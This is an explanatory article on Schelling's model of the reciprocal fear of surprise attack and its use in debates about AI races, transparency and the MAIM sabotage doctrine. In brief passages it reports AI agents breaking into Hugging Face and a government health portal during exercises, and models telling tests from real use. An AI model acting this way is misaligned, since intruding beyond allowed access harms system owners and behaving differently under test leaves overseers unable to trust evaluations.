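# Fear of surprise attack and mutual transparency about AI breakthroughs

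## The question and the terms it needs

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack is a problem in the theory of war in which two rivals both prefer peace, but each has a reason to strike first because it suspects the other might. The American economist Thomas Schelling analyzed the problem in 1958 with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. It has since been raised about artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers think one country could gain a large lead in AI before its rivals had time to respond. A possible remedy is mutual transparency, in which the rivals let each other see enough of their AI work that neither has to guess what the other is doing.

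Suppose state A's intelligence service hears a rumour that a laboratory in state B has a self-improving AI system, meaning one that does the work of AI researchers well enough to design its own successor, which then designs a better one. The source is an engineer who heard it from a colleague. A's analysts cannot tell whether the story is true, or how long they have to find out.

A can wait, which does no harm if the rumour is false, but if it is true, A may discover in six months that it has lost any say in what happens next. A can race, by spending more on its own laboratories and shortening safety testing, but B will probably notice the hurry and draw its own conclusions. Or A can sabotage the project, by cyberattack or in the extreme case by missile. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, predicts that superpowers will disable threatening AI projects rather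 than accept a large disadvantage, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the usual argument for racing assumes that states act rationally to survive and are well informed about what superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could do for a military. State A has only a rumour. If it sabotages the laboratory and the rumour was false, it has attacked a country that had done nothing, and B may well retaliate. B's government would gladly have shown A the truth beforehand, if it knew the truth and could show it in a way that A would believe.

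### Striking first

In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union could each devastate the other, and long-range missiles were about to shorten the warning of an attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute under contract to the US Air Force, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could become "victims of the logic that governs their expectations of each other". The paper later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling (1980) opens with a householder who meets a burglar at night. Both have guns and both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Surprise attack was also a practical concern for governments, which held a conference on it in Geneva in 1958. Albert Wohlstetter, who advised the US delegation there, disputed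 the view that American retaliatory forces were safe in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*.

A surprise attack, in this tradition, is a first blow that lands before the victim can respond and that aims to destroy or cripple the victim's power to strike back. The first-strike advantage is the gain from attacking first rather than second if war comes. Secure retaliation removes that advantage, because enough of a country's forces would survive the worst first blow to do the attacker unacceptable harm. Schelling compares two gunfighters in a Western. Either can kill the other, so the first shot is decisive and both men are nervous. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing early. By the same reasoning, he counts 200 bombers that are safe from attack as worth perhaps as much as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival.

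A short formula shows how strong this brake is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats a nuclear first strike as a gamble. It succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V; otherwise it fails and brings retaliation at a cost D; and it carries a fixed cost I either way. Waiting keeps the peace and counts as roughly zero. Striking therefore pays only if the prize exceeds a threshold:

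V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With an illustrative fixed cost of 1 and retaliation cost of 100, the prize must exceed about 12 for a strike to be worthwhile if its chance of success, π, is 90 per cent, and 910 if it is 10 per cent. Secure retaliation pushes π towards zero, which raises the threshold without limit.

The paper's model of an AI race has no such restraint. It assumes that whoever comes second cannot strike back, and that a leader who loses control of its system ruins the follower too, so waiting adds no safety. Much depends on whether that assumption is right, and other researchers doubt it.

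Strategists hope for a condition they call strategic stability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes it as a situation in which two sides that wish to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even during a crisis. War can still happen, but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

An attack is pre-emptive if the attacker believes that the other side is about to strike. It is preventive if no attack is imminent but the attacker expects to be much weaker later. If A believed that B's system would shut down A's air defences tonight, disabling the system would be pre-emptive. In the case of the rumour, A is worried about where it will stand in a year or two, so sabotage would be preventive. Writers do not always distinguish the two terms (Horowitz uses both, two sentences apart, for what looks like the same pressure), but the remedies differ.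 Proof that B has no attack under way removes A's motive for pre-emption but not its fear of being weaker later.

### What a state might fear from AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose system as one that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. As the frontier advances, the words people use for these systems also change. Horowitz recalls that a computer able to win at chess once counted as "smart" but was considered mere programming after it had won.

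Developers make such a system by training it, which means adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. The resulting numbers are the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough machines can run the model. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, it is an open-weight model. Compute is the processing used to train or run a model, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute and weights are very different to a foreign observer, because large-scale compute needs buildings, chips and electricity, whereas weights are a file.

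In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the possible result as an "intelligence explosion", a cycle in which AI helps with research and engineering, and the research yields AI that is better at helping. They think the coding agents that AI engineers already rely on may be an early stage of this cycle. Bengio and colleagues, more cautiously, find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. A sudden AI breakthrough is an advance large and fast enough to shift power between states before rivals can respond, and automated research is the easiest way to imagine one happening.

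Rivals would most dread an opponent gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest (2026) define in *Demonstrating Restraint* as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, cites former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of only months could be decisive. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but the danger remains even if they are right, because a government that believes in the threat may act on that belief.

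The fear of a rival's future strength stems from what political scientists call a commitment problem. A state cannot bind itself today not to exploit the greater power it will have tomorrow. Even if B's leaders sincerely promise restraint, A has no court that can hold them to it, and their successors will not have made the promise.

### Governments and the companies they watch

The question is mainly about the United States and China, but most of the systems come from companies. Patell and Guest judge that in the United States, companies have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI. A foreign government may not care much whether a system belongs to a company or to the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. Those writers treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state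 power. They had some reason to, as the US government has since awarded AI contracts for military uses to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A government may know less about a frontier system than the company that built it. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, U.S. officials may not know what an American laboratory has built when Chinese officials ask them.

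The gap has already produced something close to Schelling's predicament. Nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. No government ordered either intrusion. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

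### Seeing, checking and limiting

The term "arms control for AI" is often used for several arrangements that a state can accept or refuse separately. A transparency measure is any arrangement, agreed or merely tolerated, that lets one side see what the other is doing. Examples include visits to data centres and observation by satellite. Satellites are among a state's national technical means, which are its own instruments for watching another state from outside that state's territory. Verification is checking that a declaration is true or that a party is keeping an agreement. A limit is a commitment to restrain something, such as the size of training runs or a system's freedom to act without a human.

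A can see B's work without any agreement about what anyone may build. B can show A's engineers a demonstration in the morning and resume full-speed development in the afternoon. Verification requires a claim to check, but the claim can be narrow. For example, B could claim that its largest training run stayed under a stated amount of compute, and a yes-or-no check of that claim would reveal far less than a tour of the laboratory. A government can also promise a limit without letting anyone inspect its work.

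Washington and Beijing have been choosing among these in this way. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026 that the new AI dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported the speech, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. So there is some interest in transparency, but it is limited, since learning how a rival tests its models is very different from learning what the models can do. There is little interest in binding limits. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very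 unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Trump and Xi accepted one limit at the summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his remarks but doesn't mention how either side would check. Days before the meeting, Washington had stepped up its efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Export controls, including those on chips, limit a rival without its consent and can make it less willing to be transparent.

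In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) similarly argued that measures against surprise attack need not involve disarmament. He considered them compatible with a national military policy because they try to make deterrence safer rather than dismantle it. But he expected inspection without any limits on weapons to be either enormously difficult or ineffectual, since inspectors would have to keep track of hydrogen bombs, missiles and submarines.

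### From visibility to less fear

The argument for transparency about AI is that visibility corrects false beliefs about a rival, which reduces fear, and a less fearful state has fewer reasons to strike or to rush. In the case of the rumour, B would let A's experts see how the laboratory works. They would find human researchers with good coding assistants and no system that improves itself. A's analysts would then revise their estimate, its ministers would drop the sabotage plan, and its laboratories would keep their safety tests. B would see no sudden rush in A and have no reason to start one. False fear is worth removing because it can do as much harm as well-founded fear. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis.

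As applied to AI, this argument has little evidence behind it so far. On the related question of how AI affects strategic stability, Horowitz says the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist. The argument could also fail at several steps.

Inspecting a laboratory may not reveal what its AI systems can do. Unlike planes or missiles, AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. Assessments of a system's capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments with the same facts may judge the balance of power differently. A laboratory may also misjudge its own system, and would then pass the error on to inspectors even if it were honest. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

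Correcting a false belief about a rival's AI may make a state more afraid. Horowitz describes periods of hype, when people overestimate how effective a technology is, and later "trust gaps", when they underestimate it. He is describing how militaries view their own tools, but a rival can make the same two errors. A good look at B's system will calm A if A had overrated it, but will alarm A if A had underrated it or if the rumour is true. Information can even give a state a new motive to race, since *The Manhattan Trap* allows that a state with a poor grasp of superintelligence would not necessarily be motivated to race for it.

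Some fears concern the future rather than present facts. According to Patell and Guest, America's adversaries may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten their survival. Seeing into American laboratories would mainly help them judge whether the country is on track. They would learn little about what a future president intends. Patell and Guest also distinguish conflicts that complete information would prevent from conflicts that arise because a state will later have an incentive to break its word. In the second kind, A may know exactly what B has and trust B's present leaders, but still attack because it fears B will break its word later.

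Openness can also create a weakness. Schelling warned that inspection on the scale needed to guard against surprise attack might reveal too much about where each side's forces were, making them easier to destroy. A laboratory that allows visits runs a comparable risk, because what reassures an honest visitor may also help a saboteur choose a target or a competitor copy the work.

A state may also hurry for reasons that have little to do with fear. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which sounds at least as much like ambition as alarm, and companies have customers and investors to think of. Those motives would remain even if each side could see its rival's progress perfectly. A leader who learned that the other side was well behind might slow down, or might decide that winning was within reach and keep hurrying.

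## Schelling's model of mutual fear

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, left ambition out of his model by assuming that both players prefer peace to even a successful surprise attack. In the 1958 RAND version, he described the effect he was looking for as a "multiplier", by which a small initial chance of attack grows because each side fears what the other fears.

The householder with the gun has to worry that the burglar wants to shoot, that the burglar thinks the householder wants to shoot, that the burglar thinks the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. Each layer seems to add a reason to fire first, and whoever fires can honestly call it self-defence. Schelling noticed the same structure among people who are nominally on the same side. Two business partners may each be slightly tempted to run off with the joint funds, and each knows the other may suspect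 it. When the police close in on a gang, some members may want to kill anyone likely to inform, which gives the likely informers a reason to inform.

His first attempt at a model took the layers literally. Let P₁ be the chance that the burglar really prefers to shoot, P₂ the chance that he thinks the householder really prefers to, P₃ the chance that he thinks the householder thinks the burglar does, and so on. The overall chance that the burglar shoots is then

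1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃) …

If every term were 10 per cent, ten layers would bring the total to 65 per cent. But Schelling dropped the series because each term is a separate guess, with no rule for deriving P₃ from P₂, and the list ends when a player runs out of time or stamina. He needed a model that starts from as few guesses as possible and derives each player's expectations from the other's.

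### The condition for peace

Schelling started again with a payoff matrix. Each number is the payoff to the side choosing the row, and the rival's payoffs are symmetric.

| | Rival waits | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Attack** | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth h, here 0.5, and being surprised is worth −h. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0. Since 1 is more than 0.5, neither side has any reason to attack a rival that it trusts to wait. But a side that expects an attack does better by attacking (0) than by waiting (−0.5), so mutual attack is also an equilibrium. Schelling assumed that two players will choose peace if both can see that it is best for both. He called this a fairly modest demand on their rationality, but said the assumption becomes doubtful if peace is only slightly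 better than a successful surprise attack.

Then he added a single source of doubt. With some probability P, a player attacks even though he should not. He may be irrational, his real payoffs may differ from those in the matrix, or someone may launch the force by mistake. Each side has its own P, and both sides know both numbers. For a player who faces a rival with probability P, the two choices are worth

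Waiting: (1 − P) × 1 − P × h

Attacking: (1 − P) × h + P × 0

Waiting is better if 1 − P − Ph is greater than h − Ph. The term Ph cancels, which leaves the condition for peace:

P < 1 − h

With h at 0.5, a player can tolerate a rival who is up to 50 per cent likely to attack for no good reason.

Suppose P is 0.2 on both sides. By the formula, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so both sides choose to wait. Schelling's own figure for waiting is a little lower, at 0.64, because he also counts the 20 per cent chance that a player who decides to wait will attack by mistake. This correction cannot change the decision, since it only mixes some of the value of attacking into the value of waiting.

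If the rival's P rises to 0.8, waiting is worth −0.14 to the safer player and attacking is worth 0.1, so he attacks. The rival would still have preferred peace (0.46 for waiting against 0.4 for attacking), but he can predict the attack, so he attacks too. If P is 0.8 on both sides, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would gain from an enforceable promise to wait.

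The limit of 50 per cent depends on the assumption that being surprised costs no more than a successful surprise gains. Schelling's general formula drops it:

P / (1 − P) < (cost of attacking by mistake) / (cost of failing to attack by mistake)

In the original matrix, both losses are 0.5. If the loss from being surprised were 10 instead, the tolerable P would fall to just under 5 per cent. A government that expects to lose everything if caught unprepared can therefore find a small risk intolerable, even if it has no wish to attack.

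### Why calculation stops the spiral

Schelling found that the fears of two calculating players do not compound, even though each must consider his rival's P and also the rival's worry about the player's own. If either side's basic probability is over the limit, both attack for certain. Otherwise, each attacks only with the probability assumed at the start.

This is because the players need only one step of reasoning. Suppose the householder and the burglar each know both basic probabilities, and neither probability is high enough to make the other man shoot. Then neither has to fear being shot in self-defence, or fear that the other fears it. If one of the probabilities is high enough, the other man shoots for that reason alone, and further layers of fear make no difference.

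If one side's P stays at 0.2 while the other's rises to 0.5, the value of peace falls gradually, to 0.25 for the safer player and 0.55 for the riskier one. Just past 0.5, both values drop abruptly to 0. This drop would occur at the same point even if the lower probability were zero, so making the safer side safer would not prevent it.

Schelling also let the players take turns repeatedly, with a small chance of an irrational attack at every turn. These chances accumulate, so at 5 per cent a turn, a rival has a 40 per cent chance of attacking at least once in ten turns. But the players foresee this, and the outcome is again all or nothing. If the accumulated chance passes the limit, whoever has the first turn attacks at once; otherwise both players keep abstaining.

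### Nerves, votes and false alarms

The spiral returns if nervousness makes the men in the hallway more likely to fire. The householder sees that the burglar might shoot, and his hand becomes less steady. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous himself. Schelling gives no numbers for this, but invented ones show the effect. If each man starts with a 5 per cent chance of firing and adds half of the chance he sees in the other, they settle at 10 per cent each. If each adds nine-tenths, they settle at 50 per cent, and if each adds the full amount, the chances rise until both are certain to fire. Known incompetence has the opposite effect. Both men can be calmer if each suspects that the other's ammunition is wet.

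Nervousness is a physical reaction, however, and Schelling wanted a mechanism that could also affect rational players. He thought voting within a government might provide one. Members have different values, so they differ in how much danger they will accept before favouring an attack, and more of them will favour one as the danger appears to grow. If the result also depends on accidents, such as who is absent that day, the probability that the government decides to attack rises smoothly with the probability that the enemy will do so.

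Schelling's main answer was the warning system, which can err in two ways. It may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, so the victim does nothing, or a seagull for an attacking plane, so the victim sends bombers to retaliate for an attack that never happened. More money can reduce both errors, but for a given budget, commanders who require less evidence before acting will miss fewer attacks and start more wars by mistake. Schelling writes R for the system's reliability, the chance that it detects a real attack in time. B, the chance that a false alarm sets off an attack on the other side, rises with R.

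A calculating player can now adjust by degrees how easily his alarm goes off. If his rival looks more dangerous, he makes the alarm more sensitive, which makes him more dangerous to the rival, who adjusts his own alarm in turn.

In an extended version of the earlier example, with illustrative numbers, each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally and neither has a warning system. Each side's expected value is 0.64. A warning system then becomes available that catches 90 per cent of attacks but has a 5 per cent chance of setting off an attack through a false alarm. A side that installs it alone raises its own expected value to about 0.70 and lowers its rival's to 0.52, so the rival installs one too. Both are then at 0.58, and neither can gain by switching off its system alone. The chance that each attacks the other has risen from 20 to 24 per cent.

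Schelling worked through this adjustment under different assumptions about what the players can see. If each can observe how the other has set his alarm and responds to it, the process may settle down or keep escalating. It settles if the responses are weak enough, which in his algebra means that the product of the slopes of the two response curves is less than 1. If each player knows what equipment the other has but not how he has set it, the same resting point is still an equilibrium. In both cases, the two sides end up with more false alarms than they would have chosen together. Schelling concluded that two sides with the same basic probability of deliberate attack, if they had to have identical warning systems, would do best with none. This fails if winning a war is worth more than peace, because some warning is then needed to hold down the temptation to attack. The feedback can also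 reduce false alarms. When a rival is harder to surprise, attacking him by mistake is worse for the attacker, which gives each side a reason to be more careful with its own alarm.

An agreement to be less jumpy would be hard to check. R and B depend partly on radar and communications, but also on how long a commander will wait to be sure, which nobody can inspect in advance. Outsiders would also be unable to observe a government's threshold for acting on a rumour about a rival's self-improving AI.

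### Making surprise harder

Because the settings are invisible, Schelling turned to changes that a rival can see. Suppose that an attack achieves surprise only with probability Q, and that an attack which fails to surprise leaves both sides at 0. The gain from attacking a waiting rival falls from h to Qh, and the condition for peace becomes

P < 1 − Qh

With h at 0.5, cutting Q from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit on P from 0.5 to 0.75, so peace can survive more distrust between the two sides. A lower Q matters even more when victory is tempting. If winning were worth 1.5, more than peace itself, both sides would attack whenever surprise was certain. With Q at 0.5, the expected gain falls to 0.75, and peace holds as long as P is below 0.25.

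A state can also gain by weakening itself. In one of Schelling's examples, the rival's P is 0.6 and the state's own is 0.2. Attacking is worth 0.2 to the state and waiting only 0.12, so it would attack. The rival knows this and attacks too, and both get 0. If the state gives up its ability to surprise anyone, even in self-defence, attacking becomes worthless to it and waiting is worth 0.08. It therefore waits, and the rival can see that it will. The state's payoff rises from 0 to 0.08, and its rival's from 0 to 0.56.

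By the same logic, a state may gain by paying for its rival's warning system. Schelling compares the two sides to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business. Likewise, the richer state might prefer to finance better equipment for its rival than face one that feels insecure and is prone to false alarms. But Schelling warns that not every improvement in warning technology helps, because some would lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

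The benefit also depends on what a defence protects. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, found that weapons always favour peace in their model when both sides have complete information, but not reliably when the two sides know different things. In related work on defensive weapons, they argue that a defence acquired by one side alone can make peace harder to sustain, because it limits the victim's ability to retaliate and so gives the stronger country more to gain from a surprise attack. By contrast, a defence that secures a shared asset against both sides discourages either from trying to seize it.

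### An idea from economics

The historian Benjamin Wilson argued in 2019 that the idea of stability came from Keynesian macroeconomics, and not, as strategists and historians had long assumed, from the logic of rational nuclear deterrence. Schelling trained as a Keynesian macroeconomic modeller in the 1940s and published a textbook on the algebra of national income in 1951. In a Keynesian model, one person's spending is another's income, part of which gets spent again. An initial increase in spending therefore grows as it passes through the economy, but only up to a limit if people spend less than the whole of each extra dollar. The nervous householder's fear grows by the same arithmetic. Wilson points out that several scholars summarize the 1958 paper as a study of the prisoner's dilemma and overlook that Schelling dropped that game halfway through for a model of dynamic adjustment.

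This origin affects how far one can rely on the model. In the warning-system model, stability depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other, and no theorem about rational players guarantees that the reactions will be mild. Economists can at least estimate such responses from data. According to Wilson, fellow strategists soon used stability to justify deployments they already preferred, but they were less interested in abolishing warning systems, an idea that contradicted accepted wisdom at RAND. The historian Francis Gavin, interviewed on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), complains that people still invoke "strategic stability" without defining it clearly, and that simplified historical lessons about surprise attack and inadvertent war shaped the theory behind it.

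### If the probabilities are secret

The all-or-nothing result depends on both sides knowing both values of P, which is a serious objection to it. Real governments do not publish the chance that they will attack irrationally, and a rival would not believe the figure if they did.

Economists have since built models without that assumption. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Baliga and Sjöström model two players who decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons, each knowing only his own inclination to arm. Almost certainly, both players would most prefer that neither armed, but each would arm if he expected the other to. There is also a small chance that a player will arm regardless, and fear of this can be enough to push two peaceful players into an arms race.

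Schelling's condition can show how this happens. Suppose that 5 per cent of governments attack no matter what. The rest differ in how much they would gain from a surprise attack, with h spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and each keeps its own figure secret. Their limits, 1 − h, therefore range from 0 to 0.5. Governments with limits below 5 per cent will attack out of fear of the first group, which raises the share of attackers to 14.5 per cent. Governments with limits below 14.5 per cent then have reason to attack too, and the share rises to about 33 per cent, then 67, then 100. These are steps in each government's reasoning, so the whole process can run before anything happens in the world. Schelling had looked for this compounding in his infinite series, and here each rise in the share of attackers generates the next term. If h ran from 0.2 to 0.6 instead, none of the other governments would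 have a limit below 40 per cent, and the share would stay at 5 per cent.

Schelling could reply that he never supposed governments knew these numbers. He treated the basic probabilities as known in his first model to test whether known risks alone would create further fear, and they did not. On this reading, the model describes what two rivals would gain from perfect insight into each other. They would avoid the fears that come from guessing about each other's guesses, but the basic risk would remain, and if it were above the limit, knowing it would make them attack.

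Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) distinguish three kinds of secrecy in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. Mistrust is uncertainty about what sort of opponent a state faces. Misperception is a faulty view of what the opponent did. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the opponent saw of the state's own actions. They find that public misperceptions, which both sides can see, eventually give way to cooperation, whereas private ones lead to conflict. A false alarm that both sides see may therefore be less dangerous than one that only one side sees, because each side then knows what the other is reacting to.

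According to *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020), this spiral, in which one side's aggression encourages the other's, occurs only if the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise toughness on one side makes the other more inclined to back down, as in the game of chicken, and war comes from a failure of deterrence. Reassurance would be the right policy against a spiral but might be the wrong one in a game of chicken.

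### How often fear starts wars

Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, criticizes the use of game theory here more generally. He argues that its usual assumptions about behaviour, applied consistently, imply that a devastating war between nuclear adversaries was almost certain. None occurred, and he thinks that Schelling's best insights depend on recognizing the limits of the theory. This criticism applies only partly to the matrix in chapter 9, where peace is the best outcome for both sides and two calculating players can stay there. But mutual attack is also an equilibrium, and Schelling ruled it out by assuming that the players would recognize their common interest, an assumption that does not come from game theory.

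There is little historical evidence that fear of a first blow often causes war. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, explains that such a war requires the advantage of striking first to outweigh the costs of fighting, leaving no peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to war. First-strike advantages are rarely that large. In 1995, the political scientist Dan Reiter reported finding only three pre-emptive wars among the interstate wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

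The rarity of preemptive wars is consistent with Schelling's model, which predicts no attack while the basic risk stays under the limit. The risk may have stayed there partly because governments spent heavily on making their forces hard to surprise. But preemptive wars could also be rare if the model described nothing real, and counting wars cannot distinguish between these explanations. Their rarity still makes it unwise to assume that a frightened state will usually attack first.

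Fear is also only one motive for war. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) begins with Thucydides' list of greed, fear and honour. Among wars driven by fear, Reiter's three cases are all pre-emptive, whereas a rival's lead in AI would be more likely to cause a preventive war.

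## Why a rival's AI breakthrough could provoke an attack

In Schelling's model, an attack is a strike on the other side by bombers or missiles. With AI, three acts could be the equivalent of that strike. A state could sabotage or bomb a rival's AI project. A state that already had a powerful new system could use it, for instance to shut down another country's power grid and air defences in one night. Or a state could drop its safety precautions and rush to finish first. The rush destroys nothing by itself, but it could leave other countries at the mercy of the winner, or of a system the winner cannot control.

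Using a new system against another country comes closest to the surprise attack Schelling had in mind, and a state that expects one faces the choice in his matrix. Sabotaging a system still in training is preventive, as in the rumour case.

Karl Mueller of RAND, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most important tasks. The state behind in the race has the obvious motive, but Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might also attack to stop others from catching up. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for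 themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

Preventive and pre-emptive motives can reinforce each other. If B learns that A is planning to sabotage B's data centres, B may hit A's hackers or missiles first to pre-empt the attack. A can foresee this, which gives it a reason to act sooner. Mueller counts pre-emptive strikes like B's among the ways a state might protect its AI industry, though he warns that they could set off a major war. Schelling's model takes a small initial chance of attack as given. In the AI case, an expected shift in power could create that chance.

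### Why a promise of restraint is not enough

Preventive war is puzzling because fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared. In the 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon argued that some settlement should therefore leave both sides better off than war. He gave the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

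Purely illustrative numbers show how this can lead to an attack. Two states divide benefits worth 100, and A's present share is worth 50 to it. If B achieves an AI breakthrough, B can impose a new division that leaves A with 10. A war now would stop B's project, but would do so much damage that A would end up with 25. Let p be the chance, in A's judgement, that the breakthrough will happen. Peace is then worth

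50(1 − p) + 10p = 50 − 40p

This falls below 25 once p exceeds 62.5 per cent. If A puts the chance at 50 per cent, peace is worth 30 and A waits, but at 70 per cent, peace is worth 22 and A attacks. If war is so destructive that it is worth only 5, A never attacks, because peace is worth 10 even when a breakthrough is certain.

War would hurt B too. If war also left B with 25, B would do far better to promise A at least 30 after the breakthrough and keep up to 70. If A could believe this promise, it would have no reason to fight, because peace would be worth more than war however likely the breakthrough was. But nothing would stop B from taking 90 after the breakthrough, and A knows this in advance. They therefore fight a war that leaves both worse off, although neither has misjudged the other.

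B might offer to pay A now instead. Robert Powell's article *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why this can fail if the shift in power is large and fast. Suppose that the two states divide 100 every year for eleven years, and that B's breakthrough is certain to come after the first year. Even if B gave A all 100 in the first year, A would get only 10 in each of the remaining ten years, for a total of 200. War would bring A 25 a year, for a total of 275. If A's share instead fell by 4 a year, from 50 to 10, A would receive 330 in total and would have no reason to fight at the start. A slow AI race is therefore much less dangerous in this respect than a sudden breakthrough, even if A ends up with the same share in both cases.

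The threshold for attacking also depends on the kind of attack. In the first example, suppose that A can secretly sabotage B's project with certain success, and that doing so lowers A's payoff by 5. Peace with sabotage is then worth 45, so A will sabotage the project once p passes 12.5 per cent. If the sabotage works only half the time, the threshold rises to just 25 per cent. These figures leave out retaliation, which a secret attacker hopes to avoid. Mueller similarly argues that if an attack has almost no downside, a state has little reason not to try it, even if it will probably fail. The most likely preventive attack over AI is therefore one that is deniable and requires little sacrifice from the attacker, and it could come at a level of fear far too low to justify a war.

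### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* builds a theory of deterrence on this temptation. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or, if the rival couldn't control it, the system itself might threaten everyone. A government that expects rivals to sabotage its project for these reasons will not try to gain a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. They believe that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that these powers only need to recognize it.

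The theory relies on a series of escalating threats. The first is espionage, which a state uses to identify targets. The second is covert sabotage, in which hackers or bribed insiders tamper with the training data or the weights so that the finished model performs poorly. Training results are hard to predict even without interference, so the victim may never be sure that sabotage occurred. The paper compares such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

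Hendrycks and his co-authors think no state could shield a large project from all of this. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and a rival could sabotage the work during construction. They also think states should not try. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a side that felt safe behind a shield might be tempted to strike first. By analogy, the paper recommends agreements not to fortify data centres, and suggests building them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

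A state that is ready to sabotage a rival's AI projects needs transparency to decide which ones to target. Most data centres run ordinary services for consumers and businesses. If A can judge B's work only through spies, it may attack the wrong building, and according to the paper, even rumours of a fortified project could cause alarm. Inspections would let A leave ordinary AI services alone, and the threat of sabotage gives B a reason to accept them. The paper also describes hypothetical AI systems that would examine a site's code and report only whether B was keeping to agreed limits, and switches that would let several states jointly shut down a project.

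Researchers disagree about whether an inspector could tell a dangerous AI project from an ordinary one. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would be separate from civilian AI and the rest of the economy, and that inspections have worked in the past under that condition. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so monitoring them would mean prying into a state's economic and military secrets. A single enormous training site might be separate from civilian AI, but research spread across companies that also sell chatbots would not be.

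### Would anyone carry out the threat?

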